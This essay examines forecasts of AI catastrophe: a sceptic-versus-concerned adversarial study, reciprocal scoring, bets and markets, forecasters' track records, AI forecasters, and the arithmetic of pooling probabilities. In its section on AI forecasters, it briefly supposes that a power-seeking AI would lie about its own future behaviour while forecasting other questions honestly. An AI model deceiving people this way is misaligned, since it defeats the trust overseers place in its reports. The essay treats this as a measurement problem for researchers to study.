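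The groups also differed in how far they trusted theory. Both gave a 5% chance that, by 2030, experts chosen by the concerned side would agree that a theoretical solution to the alignment problem should work. If that happened, the median concerned participant's estimate of catastrophe would drop from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. The sceptics' distrust of the other side's experts may explain some of this, but they were just as unmoved by theoretical arguments for danger. They accepted that an AI system might seek power for its own ends, but wanted to see one do it before treating it as likely.

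Each side also thought the other was making the extraordinary claim. The sceptics started from a world that usually changes slowly, where it would be astonishing for everyone to die suddenly. The concerned group started from the extinctions of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. A participant with the alias Teshi observed that sceptics multiply the probabilities of the steps needed for extinction, while the concerned multiply those of the steps needed for survival. Carlsmith and Soares had argued over the same two chains of steps.

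### Agreement over a thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of harms over a much longer period. A bad outcome now included extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average wellbeing to below 4 out of 10, in each case because of AI. These are the medians:

| When the bad outcome happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
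| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not at all in this period | 60% | 70% |

Subtracting the last row from 100% gives the study's most conciliatory result: the concerned group put the chance of a bad outcome within a thousand years at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. (The columns don't add up to exactly 100% because each figure is a separate median.)

Two changes produced this agreement, a wider set of harms and a later deadline. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned median was about 170 times the sceptics' median. Widening the set of harms while keeping the 2100 deadline cut that ratio to less than five, and extending the deadline to 3023 cut it to 1.3. In percentage points, though, the wider set of harms increased the gap from 20 to 27, and only the later deadline reduced it, to 10. The choice between comparing ratios and comparing differences therefore partly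 determines whether we conclude that the two sides mainly disagree about how bad AI will be or about when things will go wrong.

The sceptics gave a higher probability than the concerned group (4% against 2%) to people's misuse of AI causing a large fall in wellbeing by 2100, so they weren't optimistic about AI in general. The two groups disagreed most about whether AI would deliberately cause extinction, which the concerned group put at 12% and the sceptics at 0.02%. One sceptic said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

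The thousand-year figures are very speculative and don't bring the groups much closer on what to do now. Expecting the danger before 2100 is a reason to act immediately, but someone who expects most of it after 2200 can reasonably hope that later generations will know more.

### How such projects go in other fields

Stubborn disagreement is normal in adversarial collaborations. Isch, Tetlock and Clark surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such collaborations for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025). About 34% said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. One said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider." Nobody said the results favoured their opponent's theory over their own, and five complained that their opponent hadn't moved far enough.

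Even so, 27 of the 29 would take part in another one, and most thought the work was better than their usual research. These results are probably too positive, because nobody who had abandoned a project replied. Philip Tetlock also worked on the AI study and has long promoted the method, so the survey isn't independent.

Unlike the AI participants, the scholars in these projects could run an experiment. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* gives the example of the Transparent Psi Project, which brought together believers in extrasensory perception and their critics, who could agree on a test and then see the result. The participants in the AI project could only talk, read and make forecasts, and their best test may not produce an answer until 2030. They had so little new evidence that a dramatic change of mind would have been strange.

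An experiment can still be a poor test, though. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which comes from a collaboration between proponents of rival theories of consciousness, warns that the search for a test on which every theory makes a prediction can end in a compromise, and the test may then concern something peripheral to the theories. The cruxes for AI risk could have had the same problem, since participants needed events that observers could check by 2030. The dispute over what goals a far more capable AI system would have is more central, but nobody could settle it by then.

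### Why so few minds changed

How the organisers chose participants explains part of the result. They wanted people who disagreed strongly, and every sceptic had already been through the XPT's debates and still ended up below 1%. The study shows that opposite views can persist through a lot of good-faith argument, but it doesn't show how someone who starts at 3% or 5% would react to the same eight weeks. With only eleven people on each side, a few different recruits could also have moved the medians noticeably.

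Loyalty to one's own camp may have contributed. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether, by 2030, the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. For the concerned group, the most informative question resolving by then was whether alignment researchers would halve their estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would mostly take a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of new evidence, rather than just follow the group. The concerned participants who lowered their estimates during the project offer some support for this, because they were responding to news that officials had begun to share their worry. But people who were already worried would find that news easy to accept.

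Differences in worldview fit more of the evidence. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes Robert Aumann's theorem that rational people must end up agreeing if they start with the same prior beliefs, know each other's estimates, and know that they are all rational. The participants could see one another's estimates, but they started from very different beliefs and often distrusted the other side's reasoning, so their disagreement doesn't prove that anyone was irrational.

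"Worldview" can become a label for whatever disagreement the other explanations don't account for. The worldview explanation would be more convincing if it also predicted something else, such as the same people splitting the same way over an unrelated question where a theoretical argument conflicts with a long track record. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest looking for this pattern in other debates and checking whether people who trust theoretical arguments are better or worse forecasters.

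Better indicators would probably narrow the gap between the two groups but not close it. Participants gave estimates for one crux at a time, so the study can't show how several surprises together would change their forecasts. In the later study by McCaslin and colleagues, superforecasters put the risk about eleven times as high if four leading warning signs all appeared. The same proportional increase would take the median sceptic from 0.12% to about 1.3%, still far below the concerned group's 20%.

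People may also be poor judges of what would change their minds. When the concerned participants spent ten minutes on a question about two AI disasters of increasing size, their median estimate of catastrophe if both happened was 37%. When they spent an hour on it, the median was 17%, so the disasters went from greatly raising their estimate of catastrophe to slightly lowering it. They had also said that adopting several specific American AI policies would make little difference to their estimates, yet a few weeks later some lowered them just because politicians were paying attention. If these predictions are unreliable, some of the questions that scored zero may matter, and the METR finding may matter less than the participants expected.

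One way to find out is to hold people to their predictions. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock et al., 2023) proposes that opposing schools of thought negotiate reputational bets, with scorecards that give them an incentive to honour the bets. The participants in the 2023 project have already written down what they would believe after each answer, but they did so under aliases, so they can quietly ignore those commitments. A sceptic who had publicly promised to raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if METR found the three abilities would have to raise it or explain why not. A concerned participant would face the same choice about lowering their estimate in 2031 if METR had found nothing.

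## Scoring forecasts whose answer comes late or never

Public promises would hold forecasters to their word, but nobody would learn until 2100 whether a revised estimate was better than the old one, and even then the outcome might reveal little. In the XPT, the median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among experts. If people are still alive in 2100, the Brier scores will be 0.0038² ≈ 0.00001 and 0.03² = 0.0009, both close to the perfect score of 0. The two forecasts put the chance of survival at 99.62% and 97%, so someone who initially thought them equally likely to be right should still give the experts' figure a 49.3% chance of being right.

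Human extinction would leave nobody to score the forecasts, which undermines the usual incentive to answer honestly. The Brier score normally rewards honesty because a person who believes the probability is 10% expects the best score from answering 10%. But if only survivors can award prizes, answering zero beats answering 10% in every case where anyone gets paid. Researchers therefore need to reward something they can observe sooner.

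### Predicting another team's answer

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will answer. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose using it for questions that nobody can resolve in time. It works like this:

1. Organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records and divide them at random into two teams that can't communicate.
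2. The members of each team research the question and discuss it among themselves.
3. Each member submits a forecast, knowing that the prize depends on how close it is to the other team's median.
4. The organisers work out both medians and pay people according to the squared distance.

Suppose the five members of one team put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.1%, 0.4%, 1%, 3% and 12%, so their median is 1%. Each member of another team predicts that median and wins $100 minus $1 for every squared percentage point of error. Someone who predicts 2% wins $100 − (2 − 1)² = $99, and someone who predicts 10% wins $100 − (10 − 1)² = $19. They learn their scores within days, although the question is about 2100.

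The hope is that people who can't coordinate will aim for the truth. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, Scott Alexander explains that if each team expects the others to try to be accurate, the most accurate answer becomes a Schelling point. A Schelling point is an answer people settle on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

Forecasters could also coordinate on other answers, though. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of three people who must forecast how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and who win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all write zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once they agree on any of these, nobody gains by switching. But if everyone knows that one of them, Anna, always does the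 serious modelling, the other two can match her only by doing it too.

This solution assumes that everyone who works hard enough on a question will arrive at the same number. That may be roughly true of pandemic deaths, but the dispute over AI risk exists because some people who have studied it for years arrive at 0.1% and others at 25%.

### Evidence and the pull of consensus

Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested the method on questions that would soon have answers. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. The first competed for prizes based on accuracy, the second competed for prizes based on how close their forecasts were to those of a superforecaster panel, and the third entered a lottery in which accuracy didn't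 matter.

On a standardised measure of error, where lower is better, the medians were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the lottery group. The first two were statistically indistinguishable, and both clearly beat the third. When the researchers also scored the ranges people gave around their best guesses, the accuracy group did slightly better than the reciprocal group (−0.61 against −0.51). Over less than four weeks, then, reciprocal scoring worked nearly as well as scoring against actual outcomes. But it had a considerable advantage, because the target was a panel of 17 superforecasters who were more accurate than the participants, and nobody knows which panel should be the target for questions about extinction.

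In a second study, in August 2020, two teams of about a dozen top forecasters predicted how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under each of 13 policies, such as a mask mandate or a three-week stay-at-home order. The teams never communicated, but they ranked the policies in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.83). Most of these forecasts could never have been scored against actual deaths, because at most one of the 13 scenarios would happen. Organisers could use the same approach to score forecasts for both slow and rapid AI progress.

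The COVID forecasters were less accurate about total deaths. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, but just under 379,000 people died, which was near the upper end of what they considered likely. For 2021 their median was about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Independent teams can agree about which policy works best and still badly underestimate the size of the problem. In the 2022 paper, Karger and colleagues accept that agreement between teams may reflect "shared misconceptions".

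They also have a model of what a forecaster will do. A person cares about the truth with weight α and about the prize with weight π, so the best answer is

(α × own belief + π × expected median) / (α + π).

If people expect other careful forecasters to reach the same conclusion as they do, the two terms are equal and their best answer is their honest one. But someone who believes 10% and expects the other team's median to be 1% should answer 5.5% if the weights are equal. If the prize matters nine times as much as the truth, the answer drops to 1.9%. A dissenter with a good argument therefore has a reason to hide it, and the reason gets stronger as the prize grows.

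After the COVID tournament, 12 of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey said they always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they sometimes deviated from them, by about 15% on average. That is reassuring for COVID, on which the forecasters mostly agreed, but forecasters would be much more tempted to misreport their beliefs on a question where the two sides' forecasts differ a hundredfold.

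Karger and colleagues suggest precautions including anonymous teams, rewards for good written reasoning, and large teams that share information freely. If each member of a team of 50 has a 10% chance of finding an obscure but important article, the chance that all 50 miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A forecaster who has read the article can then expect the other team to know about it too. But one member's discovery won't move the team's median unless that member persuades others, and very few people in the XPT were persuaded by four months of argument.

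A safer design asks forecasters for both their own probability and the one they expect others to give. The XPT did this, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the people who best predicted others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This is not strong evidence for the lower estimates, because people tend to assume that others think as they do. If a group's median is 1%, a participant at 0.5% who makes this assumption will predict the others' views well and one at 20% will predict them badly, even if neither knows more about AI than the other.

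The 2022 paper also proposes a method that stays closer to observable events, in which forecasters earn credit when their explanations make other people's short-run forecasts more accurate. Suppose a reader moves from 30% to 60% after reading an explanation. If the event happens, the reader's squared error falls from 0.49 to 0.16 and the forecaster who wrote the explanation earns 0.33. If it doesn't, the error rises from 0.09 to 0.36 and the forecaster loses 0.27. The method works only for events that resolve soon.

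### Bets and market prices

Another option is a bet that pays the person who expects doom up front, so that both sides put money behind their opinions and neither has to collect after the world ends. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100. If AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky has to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation.

The probability implied by these terms depends on how Yudkowsky values money now against money later, because the bet is also a loan. He gets $100 and expects to repay $200 × (1 − p), where p is his probability that the world ends. Doubling the money over 13 years amounts to interest of about 5.5% a year above inflation. If $100 in 2017 is worth as much to him as $100 in 2030, he breaks even at p = 50%. If it is worth as much as $129 in 2030 (2% a year), he breaks even at 35%, and if it is worth as much as $200, he breaks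 even at zero.

Caplan's side is just as ambiguous. Even if he gave the end of the world a 10% chance, his expected repayment would be $180, a return of 4.6% a year above inflation, which many investors would accept from a borrower they trusted. A bank loan also needs no repayment if the world ends. Anyone who can get one at less than 5.5% above inflation would therefore do better borrowing from the bank, however certain they are of doom. Although the wager is a good public record of who disagreed with whom, it doesn't measure either man's probability well.

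Market prices have similar problems. A contract that pays $1 if humans are extinct by 2100 is worth nothing as a long-term investment, whether the true risk is 1% or 50%, because its holder can never collect. A trader might still buy it for two cents in the hope of selling it for five after alarming news. The price would then follow traders' guesses about what other traders will think later, much as in reciprocal scoring but without the selected forecasters and the safeguards.

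The price can also be too high. If the contract costs five cents, a trader who considers extinction impossible can bet against it for 95 cents and receive $1 in 2100. That is a return of about 0.07% a year, which is less than almost any savings account pays. The price could therefore stay at five cents even if everyone thought the risk was zero.

Contracts on smaller disasters are better but not reliable. If AI kills a tenth of humanity, most traders will survive, but the exchange may not. A trader who puts the disaster at 10% and expects the exchange to pay out in only half of such cases should offer at most five cents for a contract that pays $1. Markets are most useful for near-term indicators. Even there, Alexander warns in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, traders exploit resolution criteria that don't match the ordinary meaning of the question.

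### The XPT's first 38 answers

The remaining approach is to judge people's long-run forecasts by how well they do on shorter ones. By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

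The experts did better on AI, though, and both groups expected much less progress than occurred. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
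| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

These four tests are closer to one test repeated four times, since a person who underestimates language models in general will underestimate them on all four. Multiplying the ratios in the last column gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts, but that calculation assumes the tests are independent. The strength of the evidence is probably closer to the ratio in a single row than to the product.

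The experts may also have done better on AI because they expect technology in general to advance quickly, which happened to be right for AI. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts were more so. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million for superforecasters and 0.60 million for experts.

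Individual forecasters from both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. Many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen, and such rules do well on these. So the no-change rule's good score gives us no reason to trust it about extinction.

Short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of long-run risk, whether from AI or from anything else, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. So neither the worried nor the unworried can cite these 38 questions as proof of better judgment. With so few questions, though, luck strongly affects each person's score, so a modest correlation could exist without being detected.

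One commenter on the XPT's results pointed out that several forecasters with outstanding records elsewhere, including the Samotsvety group, give higher estimates of AI risk than the typical superforecaster. The commenter also warned that this sample was tiny and depended on which forecasters one blogger happened to notice.

Forecasters also underestimated AI progress in an earlier experiment, which the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Sarma and colleagues report that benchmark results landed in the far upper tail of the forecasters' predictions. Superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress the most. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt did best.

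### How LEAP's panellists changed their minds

Superforecasters no longer expect slower progress than experts do. In Wave 8 of LEAP, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how important AI will be by 2040. Panellists divided 100% probability among the levels of the statistician Nate Silver's scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

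| | Mean level, summer 2025 | Mean level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The same people answered in both waves, so changes in membership don't explain the rise. About 15% of panellists moved up by more than one level, 11% moved down by more than one level, and the rest stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

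This comparison concerns AI's importance by a fixed date, although the announcement describes panellists as having updated their AI "timelines". Survey respondents also forecast the arrival of AGI, defined as an affordable commercial system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

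The institute's heading gives 2050 as the experts' median forecast for AGI but omits the assumption behind it. Someone who gave both median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. Judging by the other dates the experts gave, their probability of AGI would reach 50% by around 2057. The question's resolution also depends on what other panellists will say, so, like reciprocal scoring, it partly tests how well people predict opinion.

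A shorter-term forecast was almost out of date before the survey closed. Panellists estimated the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an AI model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, with more than seven months of the year left, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. All three groups had expected the record to at least double, but this result already exceeded the public's forecast and was within half an hour of the other two.

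### AI systems as forecasters

AI models also improved at forecasting slightly faster than projected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, from October 2025, used a straight-line projection to estimate that AI models would match superforecasters in late 2026. By July 2026, several had done so on ForecastBench, the institute's ongoing test of AI forecasters. Its questions come partly from data series, such as share prices and counts of armed clashes, and partly from prediction platforms. According to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median on the platform questions, which more often require judgment about one-off events.

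Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single round in 2024. The AI systems answered different questions, and the comparison uses a statistical adjustment to account for this. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that some superforecasters also complained that many questions favour whoever can process the most data, and that with new AI entries every two weeks, one would eventually win by chance. These are reasonable objections to that comparison, and the institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

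Metaculus avoids the problem by giving humans and AI systems the same live questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, compared with about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The reported p-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of around six points, so the result is consistent with a small lead for either side but not with a lead as large as the one in 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

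In 2025, Robert de Neufville wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions. He has since changed his mind, and in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) he notes that AI systems held five of the top ten places in that summer's Metaculus Cup. (He works with a company that makes one such system.) So the best AI systems and the best humans are now about equally good at forecasting short-run questions.

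The leading forecasters do well partly because they know when to trust other people. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price on its platform questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August did worse than that price, and that none reliably beat it. Anyone who copied the price would have done about as well as the leaders. Questions about extinction have no meaningful market price to copy.

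Alexander tried two of these systems on longer-term questions. They gave a 7% and an 8.8% chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. He then asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres, and the systems gave 1% and 2.2%. His movement had put much of its money and energy into such a treaty. He decided that the question was too different from those the systems had done well on, but admitted that it looked bad to reject the first forecast that really conflicted with his views.

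He may still be right, but he needs a rule for the exception that he would also apply to answers he likes. The agreement between the two systems is weak evidence either way, because they draw on the same web and probably use similar underlying models. Reciprocal scoring wouldn't help, since two copies of one model could predict each other's answers almost perfectly and both be wrong.

An AI system's estimate of extinction risk has another weakness that a human's doesn't. A system that intended to seize power would have good reason to lie about its own future behaviour while forecasting oil prices honestly, so even a perfect record on oil prices wouldn't reveal the lie.

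One test of long-range forecasting is possible only with AI. Researchers could train a model only on text written before, say, 1950, ask it about the following fifty years, and score its answers immediately. Telling a current model to forget what happened wouldn't work. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus' research and related work, cites a large gap in accuracy between models that don't know the outcome and models told to act as if they don't. A poor score from the 1950 model would be hard to interpret, because it would have much less text to learn from, but a good score would be the first direct evidence of skill at forecasting decades ahead.

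### What short-run skill can support

Bad short-run results are more informative about long-run forecasts than good results are. If someone's 90% forecasts come true only 60% of the time on familiar questions with quick feedback, we should expect at least as much overconfidence in their forecasts about 2100. Good calibration removes that reason for doubt but doesn't show that the person understands how advanced AI will behave. This limited conclusion fits this evidence better than some critics' claim that nobody can measure skill at forecasting unprecedented events at all.

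Forecasters who were wrong about a direct input to a long-run forecast should revise that forecast too. The XPT's superforecasters underestimated AI progress, and if powerful AI arrives sooner, more of the century is exposed to it. But their median rose only to 1% when they assumed AGI by 2070, so completely correcting their timelines would still leave them well below the experts. Their record on MATH and MMLU is evidence about how soon dangerous systems could exist, but very weak evidence about whether people would contain them, which is where most of the disagreement lies.

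Questions about how institutions react would give forecasters a much more relevant track record than questions about benchmark scores. Examples include whether a government will restrict a new model on safety grounds, or how long a company will keep a system offline after an accident. If someone repeatedly predicted these reactions better than others, their forecasts of whether society will respond to larger AI disasters would deserve more weight. The inference would still be uncertain, because an accident that costs a billion dollars is very different from one that threatens everyone.

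The two groups' equal accuracy on the 38 questions leaves the gap between their estimates of 0.38% and 3% almost unchanged. Whatever made one estimate more plausible before the results still does, so equal accuracy doesn't mean that the truth lies halfway between them.

The next large set of XPT answers is due in 2030. One question asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. The institute will be able to check whether the people who forecast well over two or three years also did so over eight, and whether the best eight-year forecasters are more or less worried about extinction than the others. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock expect forecasts to be less accurate the further ahead they look, and suggest treating survival as a series of problems, each five to ten years long. Forecasters could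 then answer new questions about the next decade every few years, and each set would resolve in time to help people judge how much to trust the next.

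## Combining the answers and reporting them

Readers usually see one number for a group instead of every forecast, and whoever calculates that number has to choose a method. Suppose five people put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.01%, 0.4%, 3%, 10% and 50%.

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Add the forecasts and divide by five | 12.7% |
| Median | Take the middle forecast | 3% |
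| Geometric mean of odds | Multiply the five odds, take the fifth root and convert back | 1.7% |

Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 10% becomes 0.1/0.9, or 0.111. The odds of the five forecasts multiply to 1.38 × 10⁻⁹. The fifth root of that is 0.0169, which converts to a probability of 1.7%. A journalist could therefore report a risk of one in eight or one in sixty from the same answers without making an arithmetic error.

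### Three averages and what they assume

The mean depends mostly on the highest forecasts. The person at 50% contributes 10 of the 12.7 points. If that person moved to 90%, the mean would rise to 20.7%, but the geometric mean would rise only from 1.7% to 2.6%. The geometric mean is more sensitive than the mean to very low forecasts. If the person at 0.01% moved to one in a million, the geometric mean would fall from 1.7% to 0.7%, while the mean would hardly change. The median stays at 3% in both cases.

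*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows when each method gives the correct probability. The mean is correct when exactly one of the forecasts applies and nobody knows which, as in the earlier example where a fair coin is flipped to choose between two trick coins.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the mean with an example in which one expert says 1%, another says 10%, and the reader can't tell which to trust. The mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. The gap is wider in more extreme cases, which matters for safety. If one surveyor says a house has a 50% chance of collapsing tonight and another says one in ten trillion, the geometric mean is about one in three million, but most people would still avoid sleeping there.

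The argument against the arithmetic mean is that it almost ignores how low a low forecast is. Eric Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out that the geometric mean gives substantial weight to experts' low probabilities. Lowering one of five forecasts from 1% to 0.01% divides its odds by about 100, which takes as much evidence as going from 50% to 99%, yet it lowers the arithmetic mean by only about a fifth of a percentage point. But very small probabilities also depend most on how the question is asked, so the geometric mean gives a lot of influence to the least stable answers.

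A third possibility is that the forecasters have separate evidence, and then no kind of average is right. Suppose two people both say 10%. If both started at 1%, each has found evidence that multiplies the odds by 11, and someone with both pieces of evidence should say 55%. If both started at 50%, each has found evidence that divides the odds by 9, and someone with both pieces should say 1.2%. People who study AI risk have mostly read the same arguments, so combining their forecasts this way would count those arguments many times.

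Past accuracy doesn't settle the choice either. The geometric mean of odds has been more accurate than the mean in some large comparisons on resolved questions. Tammet and colleagues also cite studies in which forecasts became more accurate when researchers pushed the combined answer further from 50%. But on ordinary questions the two means are often close. For forecasts of 30% and 80%, the mean is 55% and the geometric mean is 57%. For the five extinction forecasts, they differ more than sevenfold, and pushing the geometric mean away from 50% by multiplying its log-odds by 1.5 would cut it from 1.7% to 0.2%. There are no resolved extinction questions on which to test that correction.

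Using the median requires no assumptions about the forecasters' evidence, and one extreme answer usually can't move it far. But it can shift sharply when the group is split into two camps of nearly equal size. If twelve people answer 0.1% and eleven answer 20%, the median is 0.1%. Replacing one of the twelve with another person who answers 20% raises the median to 20%, although the mean only rises from 9.6% to 10.5%. For a group split like this, reporting the two camps separately is better than reporting a single combined figure.

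These differences matter most for decisions about rare disasters. Tammet and colleagues prove that, for two forecasts, the mean and the geometric mean of odds always fall on the same side of 50%. But governments don't wait for a 50% chance of extinction before acting. If the threshold for some safeguard were 5%, the mean of the five forecasts would meet it, but the other two figures would not.

### Answers of exactly zero

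A single answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other answers are. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, found this problem in the XPT data, where seven of the 163 answers on extinction from AI were exactly zero, six of them from superforecasters. Grilo left the zeros out, reasoning that nobody can be infinitely confident, but supposed that the people who gave them meant "astronomically low".

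Leaving out answers of zero removes the most sceptical people from the group. In the five-person example, if the lowest answer were zero and the analyst dropped it, the geometric mean would rise from 1.7% to 5.7% and the median from 3% to 6.5%. The other common solution is to replace zero with a tiny number, but the result then depends on which number the analyst chooses. One in a million gives a geometric mean of 0.7%, and one in a billion gives 0.2%.

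The XPT had proportionally fewer zeros, but replacing all seven with the lowest positive answer would still cut Grilo's geometric mean by more than half. The median can include zeros without replacing them. Better still, the organisers can ask anyone who answers zero for a positive number while the study is running.

### How far apart people in the same group are

Grilo also used all three methods to calculate the XPT's results as a risk per year from 2023 to 2100. The last column shows the figure for AI divided by the figure for all causes.

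| Method, zeros excluded | Extinction from any cause, per year | Extinction from AI, per year | AI's apparent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.165% | 0.120% | 73% |
| Median | 0.0287% | 0.0129% | 45% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.0136% | 0.00548% | 40% |

The method of combining the answers therefore affects AI's apparent share of the extinction risk as well as the size of that risk. AI accounts for nearly three-quarters of the risk using the arithmetic mean, but two-fifths using the geometric mean. The choice of period also affects how large the risk looks, since the median of 0.0129% a year is about 1% over the full 78 years.

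The highest of the three figures for AI is 22 times the lowest, but the participants' own answers differed far more. The answer at the 95th percentile was 489,000 times the answer at the 5th, and over the whole period the answers above zero ranged from one in 100 billion to about 92%.

Most of this spread lies within the groups. The superforecasters' and AI experts' medians differed only eightfold, but the highest and lowest positive answers among the superforecasters differed by a factor of roughly 100 billion. On an ordinary percentage scale, half of the superforecasters' answers clump just above zero, which hides the fact that some are thousands of times higher than others. Apart from two outliers, the AI experts' answers were spread fairly evenly between one in a thousand and near certainty. They disagreed even more about extinction by 2030, with answers that differed by a factor of about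 10 billion.

Individuals can also be very unsure of their own answers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the total variation in forecasts came from experts' uncertainty about their own answers, and about half from their disagreement with one another. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave 30% or less, and a quarter gave at least 81%. AI solved one of these problems in September 2026, so reporting only the median would have hidden the quarter of experts who were much closer to being right.

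Summaries often leave this information out. The text of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on the panel's 2026 catastrophe forecasts gives medians with no range. For cybercrime, it also reports that experts see a one-in-four chance of losses of $93 billion or more in 2031 if AI progress is rapid. A similar sentence about catastrophe would have been at least as useful.

The forecasting group Samotsvety gives a good example of fuller reporting. Six of its members estimated the chance that AI would directly kill more than a million people in any single year of the next ten. The group published all six answers (1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%), the combined figure of 9.7%, and comments from the forecasters. One wrote, "I oscillate a bunch between 0.2% and 20%". Readers can calculate the mean (17.3%) and the median (13%) from the published answers. They can also catch a small mistake. The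 page calls 9.7% the geometric mean of the probabilities, but that would be 8.7%, and the published figure comes from the geometric mean of the odds.

### Belief, Plausibility and ignorance

All of these methods start from one probability per person. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026) that one number is too few. Lohn asks readers to imagine a six-sided die of which they have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank, and to consider how likely a star is on the next roll.

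Lohn gives three answers. Only one side definitely has a star, so the evidence supports a star to a degree of 1/6, which he calls Belief. Two sides definitely don't have one, so four could, and the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. Someone who assumes the hidden sides resemble the visible ones would give a probability of 1/3. Belief and Plausibility differ because we don't know what is on the three hidden sides.

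For AI, Lohn proposes recording each expert's view as a triplet, [C, N, I]. C is certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N is certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. The three add up to one, and

Belief = C, Plausibility = 1 − N, probability = C / (C + N).

The die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Two very different experts can then give the same p(doom):

| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
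|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

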